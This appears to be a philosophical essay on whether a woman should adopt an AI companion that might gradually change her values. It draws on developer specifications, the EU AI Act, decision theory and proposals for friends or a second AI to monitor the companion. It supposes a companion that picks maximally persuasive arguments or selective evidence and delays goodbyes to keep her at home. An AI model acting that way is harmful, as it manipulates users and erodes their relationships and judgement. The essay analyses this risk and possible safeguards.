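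Even an AI that sincerely tried to help its user might corrupt her values by accident. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this worry in 2018 in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. He suggested that people's values may be reliable only in circumstances like those where they formed. An AI could offer the user options that some part of her motivation can't resist, as games and social media already do. In searching for what she likes most, it might in effect be searching for whatever makes her judgement fail. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because she had asked it to help her think about morality.

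Maya's year could go wrong in this way. She might ask the companion what she owes to strangers, and it might give her the most convincing answer it could find, with no wish to mislead her. On most accounts of manipulation, this would not be manipulative, but like the skilful persuader, the companion might have convinced her just as easily of something false. Good intentions are therefore not enough, and the AI, or somebody checking it, would need some way to tell when it was being more persuasive than its evidence justified.

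### What developers and the law now require

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version has five central values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model also shouldn't adopt a point of view merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

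The Spec addresses foreseen preferences almost directly. According to the text quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, it can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as "a decision the ...". If the companion ran on GPT and predicted that in a year Maya would favour rapid building, it should not advise her tonight as if she already did.

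This is close to the deliberative version of Parfit's present-aim theory, except that OpenAI wants the user to do the deliberating. The approach suits the angry email, where ten minutes of reflection may be enough. It protects the user less over a year, because each evening the companion would serve, and help to shape, a slightly different present self. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases.

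The Spec protects people less if models don't follow it or if developers can switch parts of it off. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of the rules, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals with reliance more directly. It treats relying on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, unless she has said she wants to improve her own skills. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also help her find support elsewhere. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a friend who does them good, not out of compulsion.

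Anthropic's tests for influence resemble those of Susser and colleagues. Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason, which would rule out sulking about Thursdays, and if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The standard for reliance, whether the person would endorse it on reflection, is less secure because Maya's answer may change between January and December. January's answer seems better, unless she has since changed her mind for good reasons.

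Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, restricts manipulative AI without using the user's endorsement as a test. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if two conditions are met. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

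The Act thus bans manipulation that bypasses or tricks a person's reason, changes what she would otherwise have done, and meets a threshold of harm. Approval afterwards isn't part of the test, so a company couldn't escape the ban by showing that its users were content. But the threshold probably excludes much of what might change Maya. A companion that delays someone's goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say has hardly caused significant harm that evening. A regulator would have to show that many such evenings had seriously harmed her, and that the technique, rather than her own enjoyment, was responsible.

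A companion could also follow all these rules and still leave Maya preferring it to her friends. It might answer honestly, remind her about Thursday, and be very good company whenever she was too tired to go out. Neither company's document nor Article 5 limits how far such a companion may change her.

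## Deciding in advance when you may not notice the harm

Maya could sign up and plan to stop if the year goes badly, but the year may change how she judges whether it is going badly. Philosophers have worked out several ways to plan for an easier version of her problem, in which the change lasts only half an hour.

### Five minutes online

At one o'clock, Pettigrew's social media user ranks five minutes online first, none second and thirty minutes last. If he logs on, by five past he will want to stay for the full thirty minutes. So if he does what he most wants at each point, he will spend thirty minutes online, the option he ranked last at one o'clock.

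Suppose that at one o'clock he values five minutes online at 10, none at 6 and thirty minutes at 2. A sophisticated chooser predicts that if he logs on he will stay for thirty minutes, and he treats that as fixed, so he stays off. He could also bind himself at 12:59 by installing an app that logs him off after five minutes. If the money and bother of the app take 1 off the value, he gets 9. A resolute chooser plans to log on and leave after five minutes, and he sticks to the plan without the app, even though by then he wants to stay.

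| Approach | What happens | Value to him at one o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| No planning | Logs on and stays thirty minutes | 2 |
| Sophisticated choice | Stays off | 6 |
| Binding | The app logs him off after five minutes | 9 |
| Resolute choice | Logs on and leaves after five minutes | 10 |

Resolute choice does best, but it is hard to say why he should obey the plan at five past one. The philosopher Edward McClennen answers that even the tempted self prefers five minutes online to none, and sophisticated choice would give him none, so being resolute suits both selves better. Thoma, in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), objects that the tempted self never agreed to the plan. She compares him to a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that a neighbour has finished the job in the hope of getting help in return. It might be nice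 of the farmer to help, but he didn't promise to. And if the two selves are one person, he has changed his mind, and people don't usually have to carry out plans they have changed their minds about.

Thoma prefers a simpler explanation. The user's wish for thirty minutes soon passes, which suggests that he was briefly confused but never stopped wanting to be moderate. If so, he should log off because that serves his real goals.

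### When the old ranking doesn't return

Maya's rankings follow the same pattern. Tonight she puts her old life with an adviser first, her old life without one second and the AI-centred life last. If the year changes her, she will move the AI-centred life to first place and keep the other two in the same order. A sophisticated Maya would decline the companion. She could also bind herself to using it only for advice, or simply resolve to use it that way.

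At half past one the social media user again thinks that five minutes would have been best, but Maya may never return to the ranking she has tonight. If she doesn't, she won't have Thoma's evidence that the later preference was only confusion. Her new preference might be a mistake, or a lasting change like a parent's love for a child.

Her plan is also harder to carry out. The social media user can look at the clock, but Maya can follow her resolution to "stop if this starts to harm me" only if she can still recognise the harm. By June she might think of a missed dinner as a pleasant evening in, so she could sincerely keep her resolution all year without ever acting on it.

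White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, thinks people may plan around their faults, as when someone who expects to be cruel to their mother on the phone decides not to ring. So Maya may decline the companion because she expects to neglect her friends if she uses it. Predicting her own failings may still seem evasive, like White's example of a man who comes into money and predicts that he will gamble it away, as if he had no say in the matter. White also thinks people mustn't use an expected lapse as an opportunity to do something they should otherwise give up, so Maya shouldn't pull out of her friends' summer holiday now, and spend the money on the subscription, on the grounds that she expects to have lost interest in them by then.

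### When free information can hurt

A bolder Maya might think she should go ahead, because she can always ignore what she learns. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that seems to support her. According to the theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision for someone who will use it ideally. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

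Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example in which sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so you should stay in. Now suppose you can first find out, for free, whether it is raining. If it isn't, going out is worth (14 + 6) / 2 = 10, so you go. If it is, you stay in and get 8. Finding out first is therefore worth

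2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8 ≈ 9.3.

The information can still mislead you. On a windy day, you will go out and get 6 when you could have had 8. But the gain on sunny days more than makes up for it.

In general, let E be a possible answer to your question, P(E) its probability, and EU(a | E) the expected utility of an act a given that answer. Then

Σ P(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(a | E).

The sums run over the possible answers, and "max" picks the best act. On the left you choose after hearing the answer, and on the right you choose one act now. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare choosing after the answer to setting a separate tax for each state. A government that can do this will do at least as well as one that must set the same tax everywhere, because it could still choose the same tax for every state.

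The theorem has conditions that Maya may not meet. Ahmed and Salow point out that you must know you will update your beliefs correctly. They cite earlier work that traces failures to taking signals at face value, forgetfulness and wishful thinking, and Maya is at risk of all three. Schwarz's version of the proof, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, also assumes that your basic desires stay the same, but Maya's may change. Even if she used everything she learned perfectly, she might pursue something she now doesn't want.

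It also matters who chooses the information. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man's handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. You can bet on teal, gaining 3 points if you are right and losing 2 if you are wrong. The bet is worth (3 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −1/3, so you should refuse it. But first you can ask him about the colour. He will truthfully say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. If you take his answer at face value, either one raises your credence in teal to a half, which makes the bet look worth +1/2. You will therefore always bet after asking, and lose a third of a point on average.

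If you knew his rule, you could work out that "teal or ochre" means ochre. You would then bet only if he said "rose or teal", and asking would be worth 2/3 × 1/2 = +1/3. So the same true answers can help or harm you, depending on whether you know how he chooses them. Maya doesn't know how the companion chooses what to tell her.

In *The Value of Biased Information* (2023), Das argues that some inquiries are certain to raise your confidence in a claim. Suppose you are 99% sure that a wall is red, but it would look just as red if it were white and under a red light. If seeing it counts as learning that it is red, you will become certain that it is red whether or not it is. As Pettigrew states it, Good's theorem requires that whatever you learn is true, so it doesn't cover the case where the wall is white. Das concludes that it can be rational to refuse free evidence. Similarly, a year of pleasant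 evenings might look much the same to Maya whether or not the companion was good for her.

Wheeler sets out the traditional view that apparent exceptions to the theorem always involve a hidden downside to learning. Schwarz gives the example of reading a plot summary that spoils a crime novel. Someone who holds this view may be able to defend the theorem, but only by conceding that the risk to Maya's judgement is a downside of talking to the companion.

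### Refusing to listen

Maya could avoid some of that by refusing to engage with arguments she can't assess. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy in his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and each seemed obviously correct too. Reading other eccentrics helped him, because they were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. He decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the professors.

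His policy makes sense when false arguments are as convincing as true ones, and they nearly are when the skilful persuader makes them. Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* that you can know an argument is misleading without being able to find the flaw, and that a lack of expertise can even help you know it. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur protects a person's knowledge in this way. Either way, Fantl's argument covers only what a person already knows. Maya may know that her friends are good company, but she doesn't know that strangers lack an equal claim on her, since she thinks there is a 30% chance that they have one.

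By following this policy, she may miss important truths. A planter in 1780 who refused to hear abolitionists because he found their arguments strange would have stayed wrong about slavery. Alexander accepts that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong. He limits his own refusal mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

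He also notes that doctors ignore most exciting new studies but can rely on institutions that review them. When talking with the companion, Maya could similarly refuse to settle what she owes to strangers. She could take its best arguments to people and books it didn't choose.

### What an outside check is worth

Some new invented numbers show how much difference a check could make. Suppose Maya sorts the possible results of the year into growth and corruption, judging both by her present values. Growth might mean coming to care more about strangers for good reasons. Corruption might mean losing her friends and no longer minding. If her old life counts as 0, growth is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.8, and corruption costs 60 and has a probability of 0.2, then the year is worth

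0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4.

She should decline, although the year would probably go well. Now suppose that somebody else can stop the change and return her to her old life. This person would stop 70% of corruptions but would also mistakenly stop 10% of good changes. The year is then worth

0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 = +3.6,

so she should sign up. But suppose Maya does the checking herself. If the year corrupts her, she will see nothing wrong and stop nothing. If it is going well, she may still stop it by mistake 10% of the time. The result is

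0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4.8,

which is worse than having no check.

With these numbers, it is better for the check to be too cautious than too lenient. A check that stopped 70% of corruptions would be worth having even if it stopped half of all good changes. But a check that stopped only 10% of good changes would have to stop more than 40% of corruptions before Maya should sign up. The check must stop a larger share of corruptions than of good changes, because stopping both at the same rate could never bring the total above 0.

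A check is worth less if it comes late. If Maya had already lost some friends by the time somebody stopped a corruption, and that loss counted as −20, the +3.6 would fall to +0.8.

### Who or what could do the checking

A friend is an obvious choice. She only needs to notice that Maya has missed four Thursdays in a row, which she can do even though she would probably lose a debate with an AI that can out-argue professional canvassers.

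Maya can help by writing down in January what should count as a warning sign. It should be specific, such as "if I miss four dinners in a row", because "if I become too dependent" would leave her to decide in December what counts as dependence. She could also give her friend the password and permission to suspend the account. The letter should also describe changes she would welcome, or her friend might treat every new opinion as a warning sign.

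A break helps only if it is long enough for the AI's influence to wear off. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that a persuader doesn't need to convince someone permanently if that person comes to trust it above other sources and returns before the effect fades. Maya would therefore learn little from a weekend away from the companion, and even a month may be too short. She should also talk to her friend before deciding whether to go back.

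Small, reversible steps have a similar weakness. Maya can cancel the subscription in a minute, but she can't restore a neglected friendship that quickly. If she wants to be able to go back, keeping the Thursday dinners matters more than the option to cancel.

The experiments on screen-time limits and on giving up AI assistants offer some indirect support for these measures, but they didn't test whether a friend or a letter can catch a harmful change in someone's values. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests spending less time with AI, filtering out manipulative content and teaching people to resist it, but reports no tests of whether these would work. The 70% in Maya's calculation is therefore a guess.

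### A second AI as the checker

Maya could have another AI check the companion's messages for manipulation. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. If the companion drafts twenty replies and sends the one most likely to keep Maya at home, an equally capable AI could predict that reply's effect just as well. On this view, a much weaker AI would be a poor checker.

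Wei Dai asked Christiano how this would work for moral arguments. The checker might see that an argument about strangers was very persuasive, but not whether the companion had picked it for that reason or whether honest reflection would have led Maya to the same conclusion. Christiano answered that the checker would notice a pattern over time. If an honest companion gave a reply from the most persuasive 5% only one time in twenty, it would give three in a row by chance only once in 8,000 times. Three in a row would therefore be strong evidence that something was pushing Maya in one direction. But honest arguments might also keep pushing her in that direction if the truth lay there, so the pattern alone wouldn't show that she was being misled.

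Selective evidence, like the five favourable studies on rents, is also hard to catch. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* says it is not obvious that adding a second AI would solve the problem. Maya's checker would need to look for what the companion had left out.

A second check can also make things worse. Suppose the friend and the second AI each catch 70% of corruptions and mistakenly stop 10% of good changes, and either can suspend the account. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 91% of corruptions and stop 19% of good changes, which raises the value of the year to +5.4. But if they miss the same corruptions and their false alarms are still independent, the value falls to about +2.9, less than with the friend alone. An AI from the companion's maker might well share its blind spots.

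An AI from another company may still try to persuade Maya when she uses it as a checker. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among the strongest persuaders in the research that compared AI with human experts. It would be safer for the second AI to send its warnings to Maya's friend than to advise her directly.

### Whether binding wrongs the later Maya

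Suppose Maya loves the companion by October, and her friend suspends the account as the letter instructs. Maya could complain that her friend has acted on values she no longer holds and taken away something she wants. Pettigrew notes that many theorists of autonomy think removing someone's options reduces her autonomy, particularly if she would have chosen them. If Maya's January and October selves each have a claim to autonomy, her January self has wronged her October self.

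The later self may also be the one who is right. Thoma mentions an example from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in which a woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her request may reflect what she truly cares about better than her resolution did.

Pettigrew considers the reply that autonomy belongs to the whole person, so someone who binds herself can still be autonomous because she has chosen a course through life that she will largely endorse. This reply works well for the social media user, who approves of the app both before and after his half hour of temptation, but less well for Maya, whose later self might last for decades and never approve.

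Maya can reduce the wrong by making the restriction temporary. Parfit's young Russian wanted his wife never to release him, but Maya's letter could require only a three-month pause. She would spend it seeing her friends and talking to people who disagree with the companion, and could then go back to the companion if she still wanted to. If her year with it had been good for her, she would lose only three months with it.

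But a temporary restriction also protects her less. Suppose that a mistaken pause reduces the value of growth from 10 to 8, but half of the corruptions that her friend stops resume afterwards. The check then permanently stops only 35% of corruptions, and the year is worth

0.8 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8) − 0.2 × 0.65 × 60 = +0.04.

Maya would gain almost nothing by signing up, judged by her present values. She would have to find a better check, make the restriction harder to escape, or decline to sign up.

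January's Maya can also reply that, without the check, she would have declined the companion, so October's Maya would never have had it to miss. That wouldn't excuse every restriction. October's Maya would have good reason to object if the letter had told her friend to lie to her or hide her post, but a much weaker complaint about a three-month pause she had agreed to before she began.
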